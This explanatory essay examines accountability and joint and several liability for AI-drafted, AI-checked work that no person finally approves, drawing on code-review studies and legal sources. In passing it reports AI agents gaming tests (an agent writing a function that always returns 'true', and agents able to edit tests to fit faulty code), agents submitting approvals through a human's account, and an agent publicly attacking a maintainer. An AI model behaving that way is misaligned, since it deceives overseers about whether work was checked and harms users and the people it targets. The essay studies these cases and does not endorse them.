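# Joint and several responsibility for AI-assisted work when no human has the final say

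## What a final arbiter does, and how work can lack one

Organisations that produce reports, software or advice usually give one person the final say on whether a piece of work is good enough to release. For example, an editor approves a page for print, and an audit partner signs the opinion. Such a person is a *final arbiter*, someone who has the authority to accept or reject the finished work and whose decision ends the process. AI systems now draft, check and release a growing share of this work, and for some of it no person makes the last decision. Somebody still has to explain, repair and pay for any errors. This raises the questions of who that should be and whether each person or company that contributed can be held responsible for the whole error. The legal rule of joint and several liability works this way, letting an injured party collect the full loss from any one of those liable.

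Suppose a consulting firm owes a client a report and commissions the draft from a second company. That company's AI agent writes it (an agent is a system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools, with little human direction). A third company's agent checks the draft. Once the checks pass, the firm's software sends the report to the client without any person opening it. One figure is wrong, and the client loses 100,000 euros by relying on it, although nobody intended harm or skipped a step.

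### The arbiter's four jobs

If a partner at the firm had instead read and approved the report, doing so would have served four purposes that are easy to mistake for one.

The obvious job of a final arbiter is to catch errors. The partner might have noticed the figure, though human reviewers do less of this than one might expect. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) recount a study of 570 code-review comments at Microsoft in which only 14 per cent concerned defects, about half as many as proposed improvements to the code. They also cite research on three open-source projects in which components with little participation in review had more defects after release. So review probably helps, even if most comments concern other matters. But any person or program can check the figure against its source, and this check need not come last.

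An arbiter also settles disagreements. If the drafting agent gives one figure and the checking agent gives another, someone has to choose between them before the report can be sent. A rule fixed in advance can do this instead, for example by holding the report whenever the agents differ or by going with the majority of three checkers. But a rule settles only the disputes its author foresaw. A rule such as "send when the checks pass" won't catch an error that both agents make.

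A final arbiter also gives outsiders a name to turn to when something goes wrong, though even among humans the person who answers for the work need not have decided everything in it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, drew on more than 100 experts. Its writing team jointly had full discretion over the content, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries gave only technical feedback. Yet under the report's disclaimer, the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, "has ultimate responsibility for it", even though the text does not necessarily represent his views. The name can also be a company's. According to *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and AI systems, when no person or company is named, reviews after a failure find no clear owner and teams learn to avoid blame instead of learning from the error.

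Finally, the partner has a personal reason to take care. Partners lose clients, standing and perhaps a licence over a bad report, whereas an AI agent loses nothing when the client loses 100,000 euros. Contract penalties, insurance premiums and the threat of a lawsuit can give a company a similar reason, but its managers then have to pass it on, and it is unclear whether it reaches the people who choose and test the agents.

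So each job has a substitute in principle, but the firm in the example replaced only two of them. A checking agent now does the partner's reading, and a rule replaces the partner's judgement. Nobody at the firm now has their name on the report or a reason to worry about it.

### Three ways for an arbiter to be missing

In the example, the firm *abolished* the arbiter by making a rule in advance that no person would have the final say. Commercial products already offer this arrangement. Farrag and Saber read the documentation of Cursor, an AI coding tool, and found that its agent can approve a pull request (a proposed change to a software project, which becomes part of it when merged) on criteria that the customer configured once. Cursor's terms nonetheless make the customer responsible for evaluating whatever the tool suggests. When a rule abolishes the arbiter, one can at least trace the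 rule to the person who wrote it and, after an error, ask whether it was sensible for that kind of work.

Work can also lack an arbiter because nobody looks at it. If the firm's software held every report for an hour so that a partner could stop it, but the partner never opened the queue, the partner's authority would go unused. This seems common in software development. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61 per cent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, though a missing record does not prove that nobody looked.

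Whether anyone reviewed the work can depend on whether the agent counts as its author or as a tool. When the employee who instructed the drafting agent skims the result, they are a second reader if the agent is the author, but if it is a tool, they are an author rereading their own work and no independent review took place. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out this ambiguity for code.

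The most awkward case is the nominal arbiter, where an approval is on record but nobody can show that a person made the decision. Manji (2026) describes one in *Who Approved This?*, writing as technical lead of a London financial-technology startup. For two weeks in October 2026, every change to the main version of the company's product needed approval from an account other than its author's. Excluding routine updates by a bot, there were 263 changes, and all of them had this approval. For 71 of them (27 per cent), the only valid approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. Some of the agent's approvals relayed a decision Manji had made, and others Manji had left to the agent, but nobody recorded which were which. Manji says that who decided "cannot be established", not that 71 human decisions were missing, though an outsider seeking an explanation is in much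 the same position either way.

A person can also give the final approval and still be an arbiter in name only. In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) use the term "ritual review" for signing off on work without understanding it. They distinguish *authority*, the formal right to make a decision, from *capacity*, the ability to work out in the time available what the decision involves and how it could fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity for it.

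Their argument about scale compares G, the number of decisions per day that need approval, with H, the number that a reviewer can properly understand. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can examine each decision. Agents can raise G almost without limit by working in parallel, but H hardly changes. Once G exceeds some multiple of H (they write G > τH), the time per decision falls below the minimum needed to understand it, and the reviewer relies instead on signals such as a green tick from the automated tests. They argue that more tests make this worse, because a tick takes less effort to read than the work itself.

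Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data and do not estimate τ. It is close to a truism that some volume of work would overwhelm any reviewer, but one would have to measure whether a particular firm has reached that volume. Their conclusion is also narrower than the phrase "responsibility vacuum" suggests, because it shows only that no individual can answer for each decision. They themselves propose moving responsibility up to whole batches or systems. A consulting firm, for example, could take responsibility for everything its pipeline sends, no matter who did or didn't review it.

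*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loan-servicing agent that proposes to freeze customers' accounts, and a reviewer who approves the proposal. The reviewer faces three hundred proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each over an eight-hour day. The book uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person whom an organisation places in the process to absorb the blame for a failure, without the authority or information to prevent it. It concludes that the company is still responsible for the frozen accounts, but notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between a company that uses an agent and the person who reviews the agent's work. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, describes such a reviewer as "formally responsible but practically powerless" without time, criteria, access to the evidence,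 training, and authority to reject.

An arbiter in name only is arguably worse for the client than none, because the recorded approval encourages the client to trust the work without good reason. A firm that admits "no person approved this" at least gives fair warning. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that companies record who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it, and what happened. Recording who could have overruled it is the most valuable part, since ordinary approval logs leave that out.

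### Cause, blame, answering and paying

"Who is responsible for the wrong figure?" can mean four different things, and people who seem to disagree are often answering different questions.

*Causal responsibility* means having helped to bring about the outcome. The drafting agent put the figure in, and the checking agent let it through. The employee who connected them, the manager who dropped the human reading and the client who relied on the figure are also causally responsible. Causal responsibility requires neither fault nor a mind, so even a power cut could have it.

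*Moral responsibility* means deserving blame, which ordinarily requires that one could have known better and done otherwise. A manager who heard that the drafting agent garbled numbers and still stopped having a person read the drafts deserves some blame. An engineer at the drafting company who tested the agent thoroughly may deserve none. It is quite possible that nobody deserves much, because the system's operator could not predict what it would do and the machine cannot bear the blame instead. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) holds that digital systems can never rationally count as moral agents, so organisations must allocate all responsibility to people. That is a strong claim, but the client's position does not depend on it, because blaming the agent recovers no money.

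*Accountability* means having to explain an error, put it right and accept the consequences. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) start from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, "a relationship between an actor and a forum", in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and consequences may follow. The client and a court are both forums. The firm is the natural actor because it promised the report, and it owes an explanation even if every employee acted properly.

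Nguyen and colleagues also list four familiar barriers to accountability, which go back to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, and the example has room for all of them:

- Many hands: three companies each contributed, and each can point to the other two.
- Bugs: the drafting company calls the figure a glitch of the kind all software has.
- Scapegoating: the firm blames the junior employee whose login started the job.
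- Ownership without liability: the checking company takes its fee under terms that disclaim any error.

Their own, bleaker thesis is that some arrangements contain nobody able to fill the answering role, and that no effort will produce accountability until the arrangement changes. Their test case is OpenClaw, an open-source agent. One such agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its pull request, and nobody could identify the person running it. The consulting example is much easier because it involves three identifiable companies. The difficulty there is getting any of them to answer, which is a barrier of the older kind.

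*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or to accept a sanction. Someone who deserves no blame can still be liable where the law imposes strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), and someone who deserves a lot of blame can escape it. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), the report of a working group of lawyers convened by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives three reasons for imposing liability: accountability, compensation and deterrence. A human arbiter can help with accountability and deterrence but is little use for compensation, because few partners could pay 100,000 euros and the client would seek the money from the firm or its insurer.

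### Why an AI system can be a cause but not a liable party

Only a legal person can owe damages, and no legal system has yet made an AI system one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements of English law, confirmed this for England and Wales in 2026. *AI and liability* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI agent. An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's wrong because the employee is a person who committed one, and an agent cannot commit a legal wrong. The consulting firm could still be vicariously liable for an employee who set the agent up carelessly, but replacing a human drafter with an agent removes one way for the client to recover damages, though others, such as a contract claim, remain.

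*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that the obstacle to holding an AI system liable is enforcement, because the system has no body to jail and no feelings for a punishment to act on. It also observes that companies are legal persons without being human, so the system's not being human is not the whole obstacle. Courts cannot jail a company either, but a company is a workable defendant because it has money to lose and people who mind losing it. A legislature could give an AI system legal personality and a bank account, and a client could then sue it for whatever the account held.

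*Operational Agency* (2026) sets out critics' objection that an AI "person" would become a liability shield for the people who build and deploy it. The drafting company could give its agent 1,000 euros, direct the client's claim to the agent, and keep the rest of its own money. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, four US states have banned AI personhood: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

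The case for still considering the idea rests on situations where nobody else can be held responsible. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, raised the possibility of "liability gaps" in which no natural or legal person is liable for what an AI system does. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats a system with no identifiable human owner as the hardest case. This is a real worry for an agent operating uncontrolled on the internet, but it seems remote for commissioned work. Matthew Lavy, a barrister who helped draft the taskforce's statement, told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI".

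### Harmful work and poor work

The legal rules differ according to whether the work harmed someone or merely fell short. Three versions of the consulting report show the difference.

In one version every figure is right, but the analysis is thin and the prose is padded. The client's only loss is that the report is worse than what it paid for. This is merely poor work, and the client can seek a remedy under its contract with the firm, such as a corrected report, a lower price, or perhaps its money back. An outsider who finds the report useless has no claim, because ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

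In another version, the report misstates the load a building's floor can carry, and the floor collapses on a visitor. The visitor has no contract with anyone in the chain, but can still sue for negligence any party that owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused a foreseeable kind of injury. If a defective product caused the harm, some legal systems don't require carelessness.

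The 100,000-euro version falls between these two. The client lost well over the price of the report, but it lost only money, and outside contract, courts in many countries compensate that much less readily than a broken leg. The client can rely on its contract with the firm, and possibly on the rules about careless false statements. A&O Shearman reports in *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* that, on the taskforce's analysis, someone may be liable for an AI chatbot's misstatement if the chatbot made it on that person's behalf or that person adopted it. The firm sent the report to its client to fulfil their contract, so it would struggle to argue that the figure was somebody else's statement, even though nobody at the firm had read it.

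## Software that no person decides to accept

Software projects keep better records of who accepted what than most other kinds of work do. GitHub, a site that hosts many of them, records which account proposed, approved and merged each pull request and when, but not whether the person behind the account had read any of the code.

### A team that forbids code review

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can access which systems. In July 2025, its co-founder Justin McCarthy and two colleagues started a team to find out how far they could get without writing code by hand. McCarthy (2026) set out the two rules they arrived at in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

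People still decide what the software is for. StrongDM explains on its company blog that its staff specify what the system should do, which situations it has to handle and which constraints matter. Agents then write the code, try it out and revise it until it works.

It is hard to know whether the software works. Programmers normally rely on tests, small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the right answer. Suppose a test expects the answer "true" when an employee with permission tries to open a file. An agent can pass the test by writing a function that always returns "true", which also lets everybody else open the file. McCarthy reports that the team's agents took shortcuts of this kind. An agent that can edit the tests can also change a test to fit faulty code.

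So the team wrote *scenarios*, descriptions of how a customer would use the product from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase to hide them from the agents. A scenario might follow a new employee who asks for access to a document, gets it, and loses it on leaving the company. To run thousands of these an hour, the team had agents build working imitations of Slack, Google Drive and other services that the product connects to. A language model judges the results, and the team measures *satisfaction*, the fraction of all runs through all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working until the hidden scenarios pass and continue to pass.

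*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but effective. Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, was surprised to find anyone building security software this way. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage, and Willison doubts that many businesses could afford it.

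Somebody at StrongDM still decides what is good enough, but does so by setting a passing score in advance. If 97 per cent is enough, the failures in the remaining 3 per cent might be trivial, or one of them might let a former employee still read the payroll. A model that judges the runs may also miss the same things as the model that wrote the code. McCarthy's essay doesn't give the team's required score or any figures for errors after release, so readers can't tell from it how well the method works.

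Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* asks who would be liable if an access system built like this failed, and suggests the three engineers, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. It also points out that AI-built products come with the same "as is" disclaimers that software companies have used for decades, although those companies had people reading the code. Accountability looks fairly simple here, however a court would treat the disclaimers. StrongDM adopted the rule, its chief technology officer published it under his own name, and a customer with a broken product knows whom to ask for an explanation.

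Some people who like the factory model do not accept the ban on reading code. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) recommends that people keep reviewing code where automated checks tend to fail or where a change involves a trade-off about future maintenance.

### Abolishing the arbiter for some changes

A project can now follow part of StrongDM's example by changing a setting. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that an approval from its AI reviewer can count towards those a project requires. If a project requires only one, Copilot's can be enough. The feature is in public preview and off by default. An administrator can allow it for a whole company or a single project, and can restrict it to certain files, so that Copilot might approve changes to the help pages but not to the payment system.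 Copilot's approval lapses if the author then adds more code, as a person's would.

GitHub has a stricter rule for people who request code. Manji notes that when someone asks GitHub's own coding agent for a change, that person's approval does not count towards the required reviews. GitHub in effect treats the requester as an author, who shouldn't review their own work. With both rules in force, an AI reviewer can supply the required approval but the requester can't.

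The volume of changes creates pressure to use such settings. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, merges into the main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026). Reading 30,000 changes at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 625 people.

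Anthropic sorts its codebase by risk and keeps strict human approval for some parts. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, explains that it reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Elsewhere, several agents with narrow specialities review each change. The company logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A new AI reviewer at first only posts comments for people to approve, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it.

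Clinton also writes that engineers own the final approval. For changes that only agents approved, this seems possible only if owning the approval means answering for the change rather than deciding on it. That would be a good arrangement, and it resembles that of the *International AI Safety Report*, whose Chair answers for text that others wrote. But "final approval" would be a misleading name for it, because the engineer may first hear of the change when it breaks something.

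Even when people review a change, they may not read the code. The seven engineers who rebuilt Anthropic's system for storing code still review the changes that Claude proposes. Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に？* (2026) reports that they now spend more of that time on what a change is meant to do than on how it does it. This kind of review would catch a change that nobody wanted, but it seems less likely to catch a small coding error in a change that people did want.

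Merging a change at Anthropic also no longer means accepting it for use. According to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, the company concentrates its automated testing between the merge and the release to users, because thousands of changes now merge in parallel. An unread merge there is more like an unread draft than an unread report already delivered to a client. It matters to the client whether anyone decides on the release.

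Clinton offers some evidence that automated review works. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Intercom, a software company that lets agents approve 19 per cent of its pull requests, reported that it released twice as often while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35 per cent. The figures are encouraging, but Anthropic sells the tools, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of automatic approval from everything else Intercom changed.

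In August 2026, engineers on another Anthropic project merged more than 3,000 changes in two weeks, over 200 a day, to speed up the company's website and desktop app. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that people approved every change and that none caused an incident for customers. The article doesn't say how many engineers took part or how long an approval took. At one point they had more than 150 conversations with Claude running at once, so some approvals were probably quick. Other precautions, such as trying the riskiest changes on employees first, may have contributed more to the good result than the approvals did.

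### Changes that nobody seems to have read

Most projects have no policy of leaving changes unread, but many changes still go unread, or at least receive no comment. Duma and colleagues studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests to fairly popular open-source projects, drawn from a public collection assembled in 2025. They found no recorded review for 61 per cent. Of the 12,975 that were reviewed, agents alone reviewed 59 per cent, people alone 10 per cent, and the two together 31 per cent. Only 16 per cent of all the pull requests therefore had a recorded review involving a person.

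Some of those traces are slight. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test. The researchers counted most of the rest as human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "looks good to me" as well as detailed criticism.

It would be natural to conclude that projects neglect agents' work in particular, but the comparison with human authors doesn't support this. The researchers also looked at projects that received pull requests from both:

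| In the same projects | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests examined | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| With a person visibly taking part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed by people alone, as a share of those reviewed | 8% | 25% |

Agents' work got a review slightly more often than people's work, and people took part in reviewing both about equally often. However, people reviewing an agent's work usually did so alongside another agent. The 61 per cent comes mainly from the other projects in the sample, where about 74 per cent of agents' pull requests had no review. Those projects may review little of anything. Around 69 per cent of the human-written requests also had no visible human reader, so agents did not create this kind of neglect, though they can multiply the amount of work it affects.

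All these numbers leave out cases where a maintainer read a request without commenting. They also include requests that no one merged. If a project ignored a request and never merged it, there was no accepted work for anyone to answer for.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem by examining merged requests separately. The researchers inspected 364 merged changes by agents and found no sign that a reviewer had requested or made a revision in 79 per cent of them. They found such signs in 15 per cent, and the rest were unclear. Some of the 79 per cent must have had careful reviewers who found nothing to change. The results also varied by tool. Reviewers visibly intervened in 29 of 49 changes by Copilot but only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex, which may reflect the habits of the projects that used each. The researchers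 could find no reason for a third of the 353 rejections, so an author can have a request rejected without anyone explaining why.

Reviewers say they are more demanding than this. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. When some doubt remained about a change, 44 per cent said they would block it if it came from an AI system, and 19 per cent if it came from a person. Some also worried that unclear ownership would leave them with nobody to ask when the code broke later. This was a reason to pause the review for 29 per cent with AI-written changes and 15 per cent with human-written ones.

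Few projects have turned that worry into a rule. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, of which 118 had a policy on AI contributions. About 87 of those policies (74 per cent) required a person to be involved. Reviewers may have become stricter since 2025, or they may have described in the survey what they would do with more time.

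### Approvals that may or may not be decisions

Manji's company, Bashi AI, builds software that analyses borrowers' confidential financial documents. Its three engineers were preparing for a security audit and wanted to show the auditor that a second person had examined every change, so they required each change to have a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. In the first week under this rule, 17 changes went in before they were approved, and four of those never got an approval. From 3 October until the study ended on 16 October, all 263 changes to the main version met the requirement, excluding a bot's routine updates. For 71 of those changes, the only approval was submitted by an agent.

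Those 71 approvals did not break the rule, because the agents had no GitHub accounts and used people's accounts instead. When a colleague proposed a change, one of Manji's agents would review it, check that the tests had passed, and submit an approval from Manji's account, which met the requirement for approval from a different account. In 57 of the 71 cases, the colleague's change also showed signs of an agent's work. In those cases one agent had helped write the code and another had submitted the approval, but to an auditor it would look like one engineer checking another's work.

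Anywhere from none to all 71 of the changes that agents approved could have been accepted without any person deciding on them. An agent may have been carrying out a decision that Manji had already made, or Manji may have left the decision to the agent. The saved transcripts can't separate the two cases, because they show that an agent issued the command to approve but not who decided that it should.

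The other 192 changes had an approval from one of the two engineers' accounts, but those approvals don't reflect human judgement alone. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. The engineer then read the agents' findings, tested them against real data and decided whether to approve. The engineer did make a real decision, and once found a test that passed in the official checks but failed in three out of five runs on the engineer's machine. However, the engineer did not claim to have read every line, and someone who checks an agent's findings may not notice what the agent missed.

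The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that an error be fixed. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded both as ordinary ones, and both changes were merged with the condition unmet. A person had made a decision, but the software that acted on it recorded only the approval, without the condition.

Agents at Bashi AI also had credentials that gave them access to the approval rule itself, so the rule was only as secure as the limits on those credentials.

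By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes were in the version that customers use. Manji expects an auditor to read the approvals as the technical lead's own, and plans to disclose how the agents submitted them. It still seems fair to hold Manji and the company accountable for all 71, since Manji chose to let agents use the account. But they can't explain any particular approval, which is a large part of being accountable.

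The 71 approvals come from one startup over two weeks, and Manji wrote the paper, directed the agents and managed the engineers who answered the questions. The figure of 27 per cent may not hold elsewhere. But any company that lets agents work through employees' accounts would have the same trouble telling the two kinds of approval apart, and might not have thought to check.

### Do agents' changes need more repair?

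All this would matter less if the unread changes were sound. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) comes closest to testing whether they are, by measuring which merged pull requests soon needed a fix. The researchers searched the 30 days after each merge for later changes to the same files that were presented as fixes. Two of them classified a sample of these changes and a language model classified the rest, keeping only those that corrected the original merged change. One researcher then rechecked a sample of the fixes the model had accepted and confirmed 90 per cent of them.

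In the period when the researchers could compare the two, 74 of 2,012 changes by agents needed a fix (3.7 per cent), compared with 95 of 4,063 changes by people (2.3 per cent). Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.39, so the true odds for agents could be only slightly higher or more than double. The great majority of changes by both groups needed no fix that the researchers could find, though their method would miss repairs that took longer than a month or touched different files.

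The changes date from the first half of 2025 or shortly before. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, but people also give them harder work, so the ratio may now be quite different in either direction.

Even for 2025, the study doesn't show that a human reader would have prevented the extra fixes. It compares agents' changes with people's, not reviewed changes with unreviewed ones, and agents and people may have been working on different kinds of task. Its findings on review of the agents' changes are mixed. Overall, changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. But within a single project, and allowing for the number of files, a change with ten times as many review comments had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix.

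Reviewers probably comment more on changes that already look troublesome, so this does not show that comments cause bugs. The same habit could hide a benefit of review, if the changes that get the most attention would have done even worse without it. To measure the benefit, a project would have to randomly choose which of its agents' changes a person reads, then count the later fixes in each group.

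In the study, the same agent that wrote the faulty change opened 70 per cent of the fixes, and people opened 27 per cent. So an agent can often correct its own errors, which is one part of being accountable. But the record of a fix doesn't show who noticed the error or told the agent to correct it, and by then a user may already have suffered a loss that fixing the code won't make up for.

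## What joint and several liability means

If several companies contributed to an error that cost somebody money, a court may have to decide how much each of them pays. In the consulting example, suppose the wrong figure cost the client 100,000 euros and a court finds all three companies liable. The court assigns 20 per cent of the fault to the consulting firm, 50 per cent to the supplier of the drafting agent and 30 per cent to the supplier of the checking agent. The drafting agent's supplier is insolvent and can pay nothing, while the checking agent's supplier has insurance. How much the client recovers depends on the liability rule.

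### Several, joint, and joint and several

Under *several liability*, also called proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share of the loss. The firm owes 20,000 euros, the checking company 30,000 and the drafting company 50,000. The drafting company can't pay, so the client recovers only half of its 100,000 euro loss.

Under *joint and several liability*, each party owes the client the whole loss. The client can demand 100,000 euros from the checking company or the firm, or part from each, but can't collect more than that in total. If the drafting company is insolvent, the client can still recover the full amount as long as either of the others can pay.

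*Joint liability* on its own also makes each party liable for the whole, but traditionally the claimant had only one claim against all of them together. A claimant who won a judgment against one party couldn't then sue the others, even if that party had no money. The UK's *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* now allows those further claims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A claimant who sues the parties one after another may still have to pay the legal costs of the later actions, unless there was a good reason to bring them separately.

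Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* notes that "joint" and "several" have different and sometimes contradictory meanings from place to place. At common law, for instance, a claimant could bring one joint action against defendants who were each "severally" liable for the full amount. Anyone reading a contract should therefore check whether "severally liable" means liable for a share or for the full amount.

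Courts first applied joint and several liability to people who had acted together. Vandall, in *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment*, traces it to an English battery case of 1613, in which the court would not let the jury set separate damages for each defendant because "all is one trespass". In 1916 a court in Virginia extended the idea to parties with no common plan. A railway's construction work and a lumber company's floating of trees downstream had damaged the same land, and the court could not tell how much of the damage each had done. Most disputes about AI-assisted work would probably resemble the Virginia case, since the companies involved rarely set out to do anything wrong together.

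### When several parties have caused one loss

A party is liable for the whole of a loss only if it helped cause all of it. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Liability of Multiple Defendants* (2014) illustrates this with a leaking house that costs $250,000 to repair. The architect, the builder and the local council all carelessly contributed to damage throughout the building. A subcontractor's poor waterproofing damaged only a deck and the wall below it, which account for $75,000 of the cost. The subcontractor is jointly and severally liable with the others for that $75,000, and the others are jointly and severally liable for the full $250,000.

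The client's loss of 100,000 euros is an *indivisible harm*, meaning that it cannot be split into parts caused by different parties. If any one of the three companies had not contributed to the error, the client would have lost nothing. Suppose the report also had a wrong figure in an appendix that the checking company never agreed to check, and the client lost another 40,000 euros because of it. The checking company would owe none of the 40,000, though it could still have to pay the whole 100,000.

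The percentages compare the parties' responsibility for a loss that all of them caused. The checking company's share is 30 per cent, but that doesn't mean it caused only 30,000 euros of the loss. If its check had worked, the client would have kept all 100,000 euros.

If the parties disagree about whether a loss is divisible, in the United States the party that wants to divide it generally has to prove that it is, as the federal judge Scheindlin (2009) explains in *In Re Methyl Tertiary Butyl Ether Litigation*. The proof can be fairly rough. Scheindlin describes a pollution case in which the US Supreme Court let a trial judge assign 9 per cent of the liability to one defendant, although the parties had done little to help the judge work out a figure.

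### What the companies owe one another

Joint and several liability concerns what each company owes the client. Under separate rules on *contribution*, a company that has paid more than its share can claim the excess from the others. The percentages matter here because they set each company's share. The client doesn't have to take part in this dispute or wait for it to be resolved.

If the checking company pays the client 100,000 euros, it can claim 20,000 from the firm and 50,000 from the drafting company. It recovers the 20,000, but the claim against the drafting company is worthless because that company is insolvent. The checking company therefore bears 80,000 euros and the firm 20,000. If the client instead collects everything from the firm, the firm recovers 30,000 from the checking company and bears 70,000. The client receives 100,000 euros either way, but its choice of whom to pursue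 shifts 50,000 euros of the loss between the checking company and the firm.

This seems arbitrary, and the New Zealand Law Commission recommended allowing the party that paid to claim a supplementary contribution, so that the solvent parties divide the missing share in proportion to their fault. Some American courts do this. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite a 1983 California case in which two solvent parties had shares of 10 and 40 per cent. The court left the insolvent party out of the calculation, which raised their shares to 20 and 80 per cent.

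Each solvent company bears the loss multiplied by its own share of fault and divided by the sum of the solvent companies' shares. The firm bears 100,000 × 20/(20 + 30), or 40,000 euros, and the checking company bears 100,000 × 30/(20 + 30), or 60,000 euros. Each pays double its original share because half of the fault belonged to a company that can't pay.

Under the 1978 Act, an English court awards whatever contribution is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility for the damage, from nothing to complete reimbursement. The parties can be liable on different legal grounds. If the firm is liable to the client for breach of contract and the drafting company for negligence, either can still claim from the other. But both must be liable to the client for the same damage. If the drafting company owed the client no legal duty, the firm would need some other claim against it, such as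 one under their own contract.

That contract can also remove the right to contribution. The Act preserves any express term that regulates or excludes contribution, if the term is otherwise enforceable. If a supplier agreed a cap on its liability with the client before the damage occurred, the cap also limits the supplier's contribution. A firm that accepts an AI supplier's disclaimer without reading it could owe its client the whole loss and have no claim against the supplier whose agent caused it.

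### Rules in between

A legislature can also mix the two approaches, and most US states have moved at least part of the way towards several liability. The American Law Institute's *Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, a volume of its third Restatement, covers the results. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and its Restatements set out American law for courts to consult. This volume doesn't choose a single rule for indivisible harm but sets out five "tracks":

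- Track A is ordinary joint and several liability.
- Track B is several liability.
- Track C is joint and several liability with reallocation, in which the remaining parties share what an insolvent one can't pay.
- Track D makes a party jointly and severally liable only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. Parties below the threshold owe only their own shares.
- Track E applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, and several liability to others, such as pain and suffering.

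The table shows the results for the consulting report.

| Rule | Client recovers | Firm bears | Checking company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Joint and several, client collects from the firm | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| Joint and several, client collects from the checking company | 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Joint and several with reallocation | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
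| Joint and several only from 51% of the fault | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |

Track E would give the client the full 100,000 euros, since its whole loss is economic.

A threshold of 51 per cent leaves the client no better off than several liability does, because no company reaches it. The drafting company's share is 50 per cent. Even at 51 per cent, the client would be no better off, because the drafting company would owe 100,000 euros and be unable to pay. A threshold rule protects the client when a minor contributor is insolvent, but not when the main one is.

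Thresholds also make small differences in the percentages of fault very important. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer. The state's threshold is 60 per cent. Because the employer was vicariously liable for the employee, the court added the two shares, and at 64 per cent the employer became liable for all the damages. A court could not do this with an AI agent and its deployer, because the agent has no legal fault to add.

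People may still blame the agent, and someone else then has to take its share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving AI. Each participant divided the fault in two cases among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. In 97 answers, participants assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of those 97 answers, participants shifted at least part of the system's share to the victim or the user instead of the deployer.

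Much of this movement would be expected if people scaled up the remaining shares to make 100 per cent. After allowing for that, the researchers still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of the 95 answers where they could make the comparison. Under several liability or a threshold rule, such a shift could reduce what the victim collects from the deployer, which usually has more money than the user.

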